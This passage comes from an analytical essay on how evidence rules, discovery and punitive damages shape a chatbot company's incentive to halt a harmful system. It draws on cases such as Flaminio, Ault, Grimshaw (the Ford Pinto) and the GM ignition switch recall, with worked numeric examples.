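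In *Flaminio v. Honda Motor Co., Ltd* (1984), which illustrates the announcement effect, Judge Richard Posner explained why that worry is realistic. Forrest Flaminio's new motorcycle had begun to wobble as he overtook a car, and the crash left him paraplegic. He wanted to show the jury two blueprints as evidence that Honda had later thickened the front forks by two millimetres to reduce the wobble. Posner reasoned that a company may decide not to fix a danger it has learned of, because accidents are rare. Another accident may be much less likely than a lawsuit over the first, in which the victim could make "devastating use" of the repair.

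At the time, Rule 407 mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct, and appeals courts disagreed about whether it applied to strict liability. Posner held that it did, because under either kind of claim a company has the same reason to avoid a repair that could be used as evidence against it. A 1997 amendment to the rule adopted that view.

A plaintiff can still use a repair for other purposes, such as showing who owned or controlled something. In one case a road contractor put up warning signs after an accident, and the signs helped prove that it controlled that stretch of road. If the makers of a chatbot app and the company supplying its model blame each other, the supplier's ability to switch off the dangerous behaviour might show that it had control.

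The plaintiff can also use a repair to contradict a witness, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes its feasibility. Posner read both exceptions narrowly. Honda hadn't denied that it could reduce the wobble, only argued that doing so would make the motorcycle less stable at high speed, so the court excluded the blueprints. An AI company could likewise concede that it could have made its chatbot less agreeable, but argue that users would have lost more than they gained. The concession would help the plaintiff prove a reasonable alternative design, but the jury wouldn't learn that the company later adopted that design.

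### How much the rule has to achieve

In the previous section's formula, the company halts only if the future claims it avoids, minus the announcement effect, exceed its $40 million profit. The avoided claims are worth $60 million and past harm is $400 million. If Rule 407 lowers the chance of paying for past harm after a halt from 50 to 33 percent, the announcement effect falls from $80 million to $12 million. The avoided claims minus the announcement effect are then $48 million, so the company halts.

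| Chance of paying for past harm after a halt | Announcement effect | Left side | Decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50% | $80 million | −$20 million | Continue |
| 40% | $40 million | $20 million | Continue |
| 33% | $12 million | $48 million | Halt |
| 30% | $0 | $60 million | Halt |

The company halts only if the chance falls below 35 percent, so the rule must remove more than three quarters of the announcement effect. That is a lot to expect, because a judge can control only what jurors hear. When newspapers report why a feature was removed, people who had never connected their illness with the chatbot may call a lawyer, who can then look for other evidence.

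Ben-Shahar allows for this in his model. If the rule works perfectly, the same fraction π of past victims win whether or not there is a recall, and the manufacturer recalls exactly when it should. If a recall still enables an additional fraction ε of past victims to win, the manufacturer recalls only when *V* < *qH*(π − εα). Suppose π is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. When past sales equal future sales (α = 1), the term in brackets is 0.4, close to the ideal 0.5. When past sales are five times future sales (α = 5), the term is zero, and the manufacturer won't recall even a product that earns nothing. A partly effective rule therefore works well early in a product's life but becomes less effective as past sales grow relative to future sales.

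Many people sued Merck after it withdrew Vioxx in 2004, even though Rule 407 already covered product claims. Barring plaintiffs from using a withdrawal to prove a defect evidently doesn't stop them from suing, though it may reduce how many win.

### California's exception

In 1964 an International Harvester Scout fell 500 feet into a canyon, seriously injuring a passenger, Darrell Ault. He blamed its aluminium gearbox. The jury heard that the manufacturer had switched to iron three years after the accident, and awarded him $700,000. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), in an opinion by Justice Stanley Mosk. The state's equivalent of Rule 407, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, bars such evidence only as proof of negligence or culpable conduct, and Mosk held that a strict liability claim involves neither. He also thought it "manifestly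 unrealistic" that a mass producer would forgo an improvement, and risk countless new lawsuits, to keep evidence of the improvement out of an existing lawsuit.

Mosk counts the future claims that an improvement prevents but not the past claims it strengthens. Posner rejected similar reasoning by Wisconsin's courts, writing that "the effects of scale are symmetrical". If the chatbot company had ten times as many users, its past harm, future harm and profit would all be about ten times larger, so it would make the same choice. Posner seems right that size doesn't change the choice, but Mosk's prediction is more plausible for a product that has done little harm so far.

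International Harvester improved its gearbox, as Mosk would have expected, but it did so seven years before the ruling, when it may have assumed that courts would exclude evidence of the change. Harvard Wiki's *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a discussion of the case, notes that neither side has data on whether the rule affects what mass producers do.

Justice William Clark objected in his dissent that carmakers change hundreds of things every year, and that treating each change as an admission would be absurd. His point is stronger for AI companies, which may update a model every few weeks to make it faster or cheaper.

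A company can't avoid *Ault* by adding a warning instead of changing the product. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing Co* (1984), Chief Justice Rose Bird applied it to a manufacturer's warning about slippery roofing panels, added after an ironworker fell. She listed courts in seven other states that had adopted similar reasoning, though some of those states have since changed their rules. Minnesota rejected *Ault*, according to committee comments published by the Minnesota Legislature.

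*Ault* still appears to be the law in California. Section 1151 still refers only to negligence and culpable conduct, and Advocate's *Subsequent remedial measures*, an article for California lawyers, cites *Ault* on the section's purpose. The 33 coordinated ChatGPT suits are in a California state court, so *Ault* matters more for AI than almost any other state's law.

If Judge Schulman treats ChatGPT as a product and the strict liability claims reach trial, the families can probably use OpenAI's later safety changes as evidence that the earlier design was defective. If he treats it as a service and only negligence claims survive, section 1151 should bar the families from using those changes to prove fault. If both kinds of claim go to trial, he may have to tell jurors to consider a change for the strict liability claims but ignore it as proof of fault for the negligence claims. He could also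 exclude evidence of a change if it would prejudice the jury more than inform it.

Rule 407 should apply in the parallel federal case, because federal courts generally use their own rules of evidence even when state law governs the claim. The same change to ChatGPT could therefore be admissible as evidence of a defect in state court in San Francisco but not in federal court there.

A company deciding whether to halt doesn't know where its past victims will sue. Suppose half of the past harm in the example leads to claims in federal court, with a 33 percent chance of paying, and half leads to claims in California's courts, with a 50 percent chance. The average chance is about 42 percent and the left side is about $14 million, so the company keeps the chatbot running.

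### Evidence the federal rule lets in

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a recall can be used as evidence before a federal jury. In 2019 a Tesla equipped with Autopilot hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the plaintiffs use the December 2023 Autopilot recall to show that a safer system had been feasible (*Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*). She reasoned that Tesla had put feasibility in dispute by calling its technology state-of-the-art. However, a footnote in the order acknowledges that Tesla accepted that the software update was feasible, so feasibility may not have been in dispute.

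Under Rule 407, Bloom wouldn't let the plaintiffs use other later changes to Autopilot to prove fault. But the rule doesn't protect a company that does nothing. To seek punitive damages, the plaintiffs could use evidence that Tesla had known of a defect and failed to fix it, if they could show that the earlier accidents were similar enough.

The jury found against Tesla. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) said that three kinds of evidence had prejudiced the jury: data-related evidence, Elon Musk's statements and dissimilar accidents. The recall wasn't among them, so it may not have mattered much to the verdict.

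The timing of a safety step also matters, because Rule 407 covers only steps that follow the plaintiff's own injury. Suppose a company shortens conversations in March, retrains its chatbot in May and removes the dangerous feature in July. Someone hurt in April can't use the May and July steps to prove a defect, but can use the March step to argue that the company already knew about the danger. Someone hurt in June can use both the March and May steps. The company is best protected if its first step ends the danger, because nobody is hurt afterwards, but this gives it a reason to avoid a cautious first step that might not be enough.

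Federal courts disagree about whether a step a company takes after an injury must respond to that kind of injury to be excluded from evidence. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) compares two medical device cases. In 2007, a federal appeals court excluded a new warning on a cooling device that had damaged a patient's foot, and called the manufacturer's reasons for adding the warning irrelevant. In 2021, an Ohio judge in a hernia mesh case required a causal connection between the step and the injury. He reasoned that otherwise a company could exclude almost anything it did later.

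McQuillan favours requiring a connection. Under that approach, a company that halts quietly and describes the change as a routine upgrade could lose the protection of Rule 407 because of that description. Under the other approach, the company can keep evidence of the change from being used to prove a defect, however it described the change.

Many federal courts also decline to apply the rule when a regulator forced the company to act, since the rule is meant to encourage voluntary action. This exception affects few recalls because virtually all recalls under an agency's supervision are formally voluntary, according to the trade magazine In Compliance. The rule might not cover the withdrawal of an AI model under a government order, but an order based on national security would be weak evidence of whether the model had injured anyone.

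Under Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence, a manufacturer's written notice telling a purchaser about a defect is admissible to prove the defect. A chatbot company with paying customers in Texas would therefore take less legal risk by writing that it has "improved long conversations" than by writing that it has found a dangerous fault in them, but the vaguer message is much less useful to someone who needs to stop using the chatbot. In the European Union, by contrast, companies must avoid words that play down the risk in recall notices, such as "voluntary" and "precautionary", according to In Compliance.

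### Internal records and the reason not to look

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Rule 407 limits what a jury hears, but it doesn't let a company withhold records of a halt. The plaintiff's lawyers can use those records to look for admissible evidence of the same problem, such as a test from the previous year.

The rule gives little protection to the investigation itself. McConnell (2011) describes a suit against the medical supplier Becton Dickinson, which had investigated its product before recalling it. The trial judge noted that the federal appeals court for his region had "not squarely ruled" on whether such investigations count as remedial measures. Other appeals courts have held that the rule covers the remedy but not the tests or reports that led to it. If the company investigated before the plaintiff's injury, the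 rule doesn't apply.

Companies often ask lawyers to run these investigations because communications with lawyers are usually confidential. But that confidentiality doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a report that only lawyers can read is of little use to the engineers who have to fix the system.

A worthwhile safety test can become a bad investment for a company if plaintiffs could obtain the results in discovery. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault. If fixing the fault would save the company $20 million in future claims, the test has an expected benefit of $2 million and the company should run it. But suppose a written report of the fault would also add $40 million to what the company expects to pay for past harm. Finding the fault would then leave the company $20 million worse off. Including the price of the test, the company should expect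 to lose $3 million by running it.

The usual reply is that ignorance is no defence. Under the *Restatement*, which Spier quotes, a seller has a post-sale duty to warn when it "knows or reasonably should know" of a substantial risk. Posner wrote that Honda's Japanese parent company would be liable if it should have known that a warning was necessary, "whether it did or not". If a jury would add the same $40 million because the company failed to run an obvious test, the company saves nothing by avoiding the report, and the test is once again worth running.

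This reply is convincing for dangers that any careful company would test for. By 2026 a chatbot company could hardly claim it had never thought to check how its model responds to suicidal users. The reply is less convincing for a new kind of harm. If no company tests whether months of conversation with a chatbot weaken people's friendships, a plaintiff will struggle to show that a reasonable company would have done so, or what the test would have found. A written report would settle both points. Ignorance can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which often depend on what it actually knew.

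Ben-Shahar and Spier both expect Rule 407 to restore manufacturers' incentives to investigate and to recall. In Ben-Shahar's model, the incentive to investigate returns because courts can never verify what the manufacturer knew. Real plaintiffs can often use discovery to find out what a company knew, so excluding the halt from evidence removes only one of the company's reasons not to investigate.

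### The European approach

The EU's new product liability directive has no equivalent of Rule 407. Article 7 requires courts to consider recalls and other safety interventions, by a company or an authority, when deciding whether a product is defective. A court could therefore treat the withdrawal of a chatbot feature as evidence of a defect, much as a California court can in a strict liability case.

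The directive limits how far that inference can go. Under its recitals, an intervention doesn't by itself create a presumption of defect, and under Article 7, a product isn't defective merely because a better version or an update exists. A routine model upgrade should therefore be weak evidence of a defect, although a halt for safety reasons would be stronger evidence. European courts are also less likely to overreact to a halt, because judges rather than juries decide most civil cases there. Posner defended Rule 407 partly on the ground that jurors give later repairs too much weight.

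The directive's rules on presumed defects and missing safety updates may also expose a European company to larger claims if it keeps its system running. Suppose they raise its chance of paying from 30 to 45 percent if it continues, while the chance after a halt stays at 50 percent. Halting then avoids $90 million in expected future claims, and the announcement effect is $20 million. The left side is the difference, $70 million, so the company halts even though the court can consider the halt as evidence.

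## Punitive damages for continuing after a danger is known

American juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish a company and deter others. Awarding them against companies that carry on after learning of a danger can make halting more or less attractive, depending on which injuries the damages cover.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove oppression, fraud or malice; carelessness isn't enough. Malice can mean either an intention to injure or "despicable conduct" with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. Someone suing an AI company would usually allege the second kind. Jury instructions published by Justia, a legal information site, describe despicable conduct as so "vile, base, or contemptible" that reasonable people would despise it. The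 plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" that applies to ordinary damages.

The plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent of the company acted with malice, or authorised or approved the conduct. California's Supreme Court held in *White v. Ultramar* (1999) that managing agents are people with enough independent authority to determine corporate policy. An engineer who reads a few alarming conversations probably isn't one, so her knowledge alone wouldn't support punitive damages. It would be different if she told a vice-president, who then decided to leave the chatbot unchanged until after a product launch.

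This rule gives executives a reason to avoid receiving alarming reports. A jury might treat deliberate avoidance as conscious disregard in itself, but the plaintiff would have to prove that it was deliberate.

It's also unclear how much a company has to know. The chatbot company in the worked example thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its system is defective. The statute doesn't require certainty, so a company that ignores such a risk and doesn't investigate could owe punitive damages. If the company limits the length of conversations and spends a month studying the problem, a jury would find it hard to call its conduct despicable, even if the study shows that the chatbot was harming people. The threat of punitive damages therefore gives the company more reason to respond quickly than to close the service.

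### Limits on the amount

The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had repainted a new car before selling it to Ira Gore and had not told him. An Alabama jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The state's highest court cut the punitive damages to $2 million, but the US Supreme Court found even that grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties applied to similar conduct.

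In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional, and that when compensation is substantial, punitive damages may be limited to an equal amount. Viscusi points out that these guidelines aren't necessarily binding, and that jurors still have no guidance on how to turn their disapproval into a dollar amount.

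Many states limit punitive damages, though California has no general cap. Nebraska doesn't allow them. Florida usually limits them to three times compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater, with a higher limit for some companies that knowingly put profit first. Colorado's statute deals most directly with whether the defendant stops. It normally limits punitive damages to the amount of compensation, but a judge can reduce them if the conduct has stopped, or raise them to three times compensation if the defendant wilfully continues it during the case. The European Union's new directive provides only for compensation.

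### Making up for victims who never sue

Economists justify punitive damages differently. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award them if and only if whoever caused the harm had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. If a company pays for only one injury in four, each successful plaintiff should receive four times their losses, three quarters of it as punitive damages.

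In an earlier example, a chatbot company left out a $3 million safety filter because only a quarter of injured users sued and won. It expected to pay $2 million without the filter and $3.5 million with it. If each successful plaintiff receives $1.6 million instead of $400,000, the company expects to pay $8 million without the filter and $5 million with it, so it installs the filter.

The constitutional limits can keep courts from applying this formula when few victims sue. If only one victim in 25 sued and won, punitive damages would have to be 24 times compensation. If courts allowed only nine times compensation, the company would expect to pay $3.2 million without the filter and $3.8 million with it, so it would leave the filter out. The limit therefore matters most for harm that victims rarely trace to the chatbot, such as a slow withdrawal from friends.

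Used consistently, the formula also corrects the announcement effect. In the example where outsiders discovered a defect only half the time, halting cost the company $120 million, while continuing cost it $50 million after subtracting its profit. Under the formula, a company that continues with a defective system and gets caught should pay double, because it had a 50 percent chance of escaping liability. Continuing then costs $140 million, which is more than the $120 million for halting, so the company halts. A company that halts already pays for all the past harm if the system is defective, so it shouldn't pay extra. If a jury doubled its damages as well, halting would cost $240 million and the company would continue.

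American law awards punitive damages only for reprehensible conduct, so it doesn't follow the formula. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should drop this requirement and award punitive damages even against a company that escaped earlier claims by luck. He also warns against enormous awards based only on moral offence. The two approaches lead to largely the same result for a company that secretly keeps running a system it knows to be dangerous, since secrecy helps it escape claims and also makes its conduct look worse. The results differ for a company that honestly didn't know of the danger, because its victims may be just as unlikely to sue, but it would owe no punitive damages under California law.

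Jurors might not apply the formula even if the law adopted it. In an experiment that Viscusi (2002) describes in *Punitive Damages*, mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions for setting economically efficient awards. Polinsky and Shavell add that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on its shareholders and customers rather than on the employees at fault. An executive who expects to leave before the trial may not worry much about these damages.

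### Punishing the delay or the whole history

The chatbot company in the main worked example has already caused $400 million of harm and expects a $40 million profit from continuing. Halting would avoid $60 million of future claims, but the announcement effect would cost the company $80 million. It would therefore lose $20 million by halting, in addition to the forgone profit, so it continues. If juries add punitive damages of twice the compensation, each victim receives three times their losses.

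If juries triple damages only for harm that occurs after the company knew of the danger, and the company learned of it just before deciding, the avoided claims triple to $180 million and the announcement effect stays at $80 million. The difference is $100 million, so the company halts. If juries triple damages for all the harm, the announcement effect also triples, to $240 million. The difference falls to −$60 million, so the company continues.

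Most real cases would fall between these two, because companies usually learn of a danger gradually. The messages from relatives may have arrived months before any executive discussed them. If punitive damages cover all harm after the first warning that a jury would accept as proof that the company knew of the danger, the result depends on how much of the past harm came after that warning.

| Past harm since the first warning | Avoided claims minus announcement effect | Decision |
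|---:|---:|---|
| $0 | $100 million | Halt |
| $100 million | $60 million | Halt |
| $200 million | $20 million | Continue |
| $300 million | −$20 million | Continue |
| $400 million | −$60 million | Continue |

The company halts only if less than $150 million of the harm occurred after the warning. If harm accumulates at $20 million a month, it reaches that limit after seven and a half months. After 15 months, the threat of punitive damages makes the company less willing to halt than ordinary compensation alone would. Punitive damages therefore work best on a company that has just received a serious warning and worst on one that has ignored a warning for a year.

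Juries could also treat halting as a sign of good faith. Suppose they triple damages for all harm if the company continues, but award only compensation if it halts. The company's expected liability would then be $340 million higher if it continued than if it halted, and past harm would become a strong reason to halt. Colorado's statute comes closest to this approach, although a judge there doesn't have to reduce the award for a company that has stopped.

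### Which injuries courts punish

As written, American law is close to the version that encourages a halt. Under California's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages*, punitive damages punish "the conduct that harmed the plaintiff". A decision in May to keep the chatbot running can't have caused an injury in January, so the January victim should get punitive damages only if the company already knew enough about the danger in January. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court barred juries from using one plaintiff's case to punish a company for injuring other people, though jurors can still consider those injuries when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was.

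The separation is hard to maintain once lawyers search the company's records. Someone injured in June may sue over the decision to continue and obtain a worrying test result from before the launch. The January victim can then argue that the company knew all along and that releasing the chatbot was itself despicable, which can extend punitive damages to the past harm. A halt makes this more likely if it prompts more victims to sue.

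Many injuries also have no clear date. If someone talked to the chatbot every night from January to June and then had a breakdown, a jury could hardly tell how much of the illness developed after an executive read a report in April. It would probably treat the illness as one injury and ask whether the company behaved badly enough overall to justify punitive damages.

### The social media verdicts

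The closest recent case about a digital design, tried before a Los Angeles jury, involved this kind of gradual injury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., blamed social media platforms for an addiction that began in her childhood and for worsening her mental health. On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the punitive damages was $2.1 million and YouTube's was $900,000, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

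MLex reports that the jury found the companies knew or should have known that their apps were likely to be dangerous to minors, and that they failed to warn adequately. "Should have known" describes negligence, so the *Verdict Form* asked separately whether each company acted with malice, oppression or fraud in the conduct on which the jury based its finding of liability. The jury answered yes for both. The form didn't ask when either company learned of the danger, or how much of K.G.M.'s harm came afterwards, so the jury could punish the companies for their whole course of conduct, at least within a single plaintiff's case.

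Judge Kuhl, who presided, had earlier rejected the product liability claims against social media platforms, so the punitive damages rested on negligence. Even if Judge Schulman treats ChatGPT as a service, the families suing OpenAI could likewise win punitive damages on a negligence claim by proving malice.

Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) calls the award minuscule for companies worth trillions of dollars. But thousands of people have brought similar suits. If 2,000 of them won the same punitive damages, the total would be $6 billion, a noticeable expense even for Meta and Google.

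In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social media addiction* (2026). An appeals court could still reduce the award or throw it out.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for violating the state's consumer protection law. The state brought that case, and the money is a penalty rather than punitive damages awarded to a victim. The penalty is more than 60 times the whole K.G.M. award, so a company worried about how much it might have to pay may focus more on state attorneys general than on any single plaintiff. Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict as well.

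### How much the threat is worth

The worked example assumed that juries always add punitive damages when they find the system defective, but the company may not be sure they will. If punitive damages are twice compensation and cover only future harm, the company halts the system only if it thinks the chance of having to pay them is above 50 percent. If it is certain to pay them, it halts the system only if they are larger than compensation. At the one-to-one ratio in K.G.M.'s case, the avoided claims minus the announcement effect exactly equal the $40 million profit.

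Real punitive awards are rarer and smaller than that. *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) reports 270 cases with punitive awards in Florida's state courts between 1988 and 2000, of which only 20 were product liability cases, mostly about asbestos. The median punitive award in those 20 was 0.8 times compensation. If the chatbot company expected that ratio for future harm, the difference would be $28 million and the company would continue. Plaintiffs also often receive less than the jury awards. Vidmar cites an earlier finding by Viscusi that plaintiffs in product cases received only 29 percent of the original punitive award after reductions by judges and settlements.

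These counts leave out cases that settled before trial, where the fear of punitive damages may have increased the settlements. Still, they suggest that a company won't halt because of punitive damages alone unless it is unusually pessimistic about its prospects.

Viscusi looked for a deterrent effect by comparing states that allow punitive damages with states that don't. He found no significant difference in chemical accidents, accidental deaths or several other measures of risk. The comparison is less informative about products sold nationwide. A carmaker sells the same car in Nebraska as in California, and an AI company offers the same chatbot in both. If punitive damages made these products safer, users in both states would benefit and the comparison would miss the effect.

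### When jurors learn that a company weighed the costs

To decide sensibly whether to halt a system, a company has to compare the injuries it expects with what users and the business would lose. After juries imposed punitive damages on Ford and General Motors, which had made such comparisons, Viscusi tested whether the analysis itself angers jurors. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises the two experiments, which involved 489 and 206 people eligible for jury service.

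Each participant read about a carmaker that could have changed an electrical system for $40 million, or $400 a car, to prevent ten expected deaths. It hadn't made the change. The victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much. Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done:

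| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---:|---:|
| Made no cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the amount of compensation | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, as the government did | No lower | $10 million |
| Had an analysis by a staff engineer but didn't use it | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

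The change would have cost $4 million for each life saved, so it wasn't worth making by the government's standard at the time. Yet the company that followed that standard faced the largest award. Viscusi suggests that jurors took its $3 million figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to make the company care more about safety. His summaries differ on whether an analysis also made awards more frequent. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, says that it did, but the 2015 account reports no change in frequency when the company valued lives at $800,000.

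MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the basic finding but questions Viscusi's explanation that it results from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable than it was. Every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight bias can't easily explain why some groups awarded more than others. MacCoun thinks jurors may disagree with economists about whether it is acceptable to trade lives for money. He adds that simulations can show that a bias exists but can't measure how large it is in real trials.

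Vidmar criticises the wider research programme on punitive damages that included Viscusi's experiments. Exxon largely funded the programme while fighting a huge punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In one of the programme's other experiments, participants read personal injury cases that were typically eight sentences long, without hearing lawyers' arguments or discussing the cases with other jurors. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, calls the finding about cost-benefit analysis a striking contribution, but objects that the researchers judged jurors by economic deterrence and ignored retribution. If one purpose of punitive damages is to condemn a company for treating people badly, a large award isn't necessarily a mistake.

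These criticisms make the dollar amounts unreliable as predictions, but the direction of the effect is plausible. Based on the last row of the table, jurors may be less inclined to punish an AI company for one decision to continue if it can show that earlier analyses led it to restrict features or withdraw a model. But the experiments can't show how jurors treat a company that halts promptly, because in every version of the story the carmaker changed its designs only after the case.

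A memo comparing $40 million in profit with the expected cost of injuries would help a company that then halted its chatbot, as evidence that it took the danger seriously. If the company continued, the same memo could become the plaintiff's best evidence of conscious disregard. A company that expects to continue therefore has a reason not to write the memo, and without it the company is less likely to notice that it should stop.

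## What car defect cases show about delayed recalls

Carmakers have often had to decide whether to recall a product that may already have hurt people, and lawsuits and official inquiries have made public much of what they knew at the time. In the four cases below, the company had warnings years before it acted. These cases show what was happening when each company acted, but they can't show how often liability delays recalls, because defects that companies fix promptly rarely become famous.

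### The Ford Pinto

Ford rushed the design of the Pinto in the late 1960s, aiming for a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision could push it onto exposed bolts. In May 1972, Lilly Gray's Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing Gray and severely burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw.

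According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could leak in a collision at 21 miles per hour, and the executives who approved production knew the results. Ford could have spent $15.30 more per car to make the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car like the one that hit the Pinto in this case. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive in charge of crash testing, testified that senior managers left out such changes to save money. The court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Grimshaw, who had sued Ford, so its account is not neutral.

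In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount. Ford also owed Gray's family about $560,000, which brought the total to about $6.6 million. Installing the $15.30 package at the factory in the 1.5 million cars Ford later recalled would have cost about $23 million, so four such judgments would have cost Ford more than the safer design.

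The appeals court thought punitive damages were needed because the federal penalty for a related series of safety violations couldn't exceed $800,000. But the $3.5 million award was only about 0.05 percent of Ford's net worth and 0.4 percent of its 1976 profit. (The opinion gives smaller percentages, which don't match its own figures.) Ford had more to fear from the other suits, which eventually numbered more than a hundred.

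In 1973, Ford's recall staff began receiving reports of Pintos catching fire after low-speed collisions. They reviewed the reports twice and saw no reason to act. In 1974, NHTSA, the car safety regulator, turned down a request to investigate. It opened an investigation in August 1977, after Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) called the car a "death trap". In May 1978, it told Ford that the fuel system was defective. Ford recalled the cars on 9 June, days before NHTSA was due to order it to.

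The recall came four months after the verdict but only one month after NHTSA's finding. The verdict surely added to the pressure on Ford, but the approaching order better explains the timing. Ford continued to deny that the car was defective and said it was recalling it to end public concern.

Two months after Ford announced the recall, a van hit a 1973 Pinto in Indiana and three teenage girls died in the fire. Ford didn't send the family a recall notice until 1979. Indiana prosecuted the company for reckless homicide, and a jury acquitted it in 1980.

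### What the Pinto memo was about

*Pinto Madness* claimed that Ford waited eight years to improve the Pinto because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a price on human life, found the changes unprofitable. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) reported that an $11 change to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. Ford valued these benefits at $49.5 million.

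The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo concerned fuel leaks when cars roll over, not when another car hits them from behind. It covered all American cars and light trucks, not just Pintos. Ford wrote it to oppose a proposed federal rule and used NHTSA's value for a life, so the memo didn't estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. It also dates from 1973, after the Pinto had gone on sale and Gray had died, so it can't explain the original design.

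Schwartz also thought "firetrap" was an unfair description. Pintos made up 1.9 percent of cars on the road in 1975 and 1976, and were involved in 1.9 percent of fatal accidents with a fire. They had a somewhat worse record than other small cars for fires after rear-end collisions, the danger at issue in *Grimshaw*. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in such Pinto fires by mid-1977, while *Mother Jones* had claimed at least 500.

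Even with this correction, Ford did weigh safety against cost. The jury in *Grimshaw* saw other evidence, including a report that managers discussed in April 1971 on how much Ford would save by postponing fuel system improvements. But there is no good evidence that Ford compared the cost of a recall with its liability for past injuries, which is the calculation in Ben-Shahar's model.

Viscusi recounts a case about a defective minivan door latch. Lawyers accused Chrysler of concealing the defect because it had found that fighting lawsuits was cheaper than admitting the problem and suffering bad publicity and lost sales. Chrysler replied that the latch added little risk. A better latch would have cost $100,000 for retooling plus 50 cents a vehicle. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which a federal appeals court later threw out.

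### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars with a weak ignition switch. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of position while the car was moving. The engine would then cut out, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash. The recall grew to 2.6 million cars.

GM engineers had known for about a decade that the cars could stall this way. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to act. He reported in 2014 that the engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience because they didn't realise that it also disabled the airbags. In 2005 they considered and rejected several fixes, partly because of the cost. A Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to the airbag failures in a 2007 crash report, but GM's investigators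 overlooked his finding for years.

The engineer responsible for the switch had approved a stronger version in 2006 without changing its part number. The new switch protected people who bought later models but left the old switches on the road. Because the part number hadn't changed, GM's investigators couldn't understand why the newer cars had fewer failures.

While handling claims about airbags that hadn't inflated, GM's lawyers pressed for an engineering investigation in 2011. It made little progress for more than two years while they settled cases. Outside lawyers warned that a jury might award punitive damages, yet nobody told GM's general counsel about the problem until early 2014. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the lawyers didn't want any. A training presentation advised staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

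Valukas found no evidence that any employee had explicitly traded safety against cost. GM is therefore a poor match for Ben-Shahar's manufacturer, which knows the chance of a defect and calculates what a recall would cost. Liability may still have contributed to the delay. Employees who avoid taking notes and using plain language protect the company from future plaintiffs, but they also make it harder for colleagues to notice that several small problems are part of a larger one.

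A private lawsuit exposed the defective switch, which the regulator had missed. NHTSA had considered investigating the cars in 2007 and decided against it. After Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, her parents' lawyer hired an engineer, who compared her switch with a newer one and found that GM had changed the part. The lawyer confronted the GM engineer responsible for the switch with this evidence in April 2013, and GM began the recall ten months later.

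GM set up a compensation fund run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg. It received 4,343 claims and accepted 399, including 124 for deaths. GM had initially linked the switch to 13 deaths. The fund paid people even if their own bad driving had contributed to the crash, so it probably accepted some claims that would have failed in court.

| What GM paid for | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Claims accepted by the fund | $595 million |
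| Settlement of about 1,400 other injury and death claims | $275 million |
| Settlement with shareholders | $300 million |
| Settlement of a federal criminal case over concealing the defect | $900 million |
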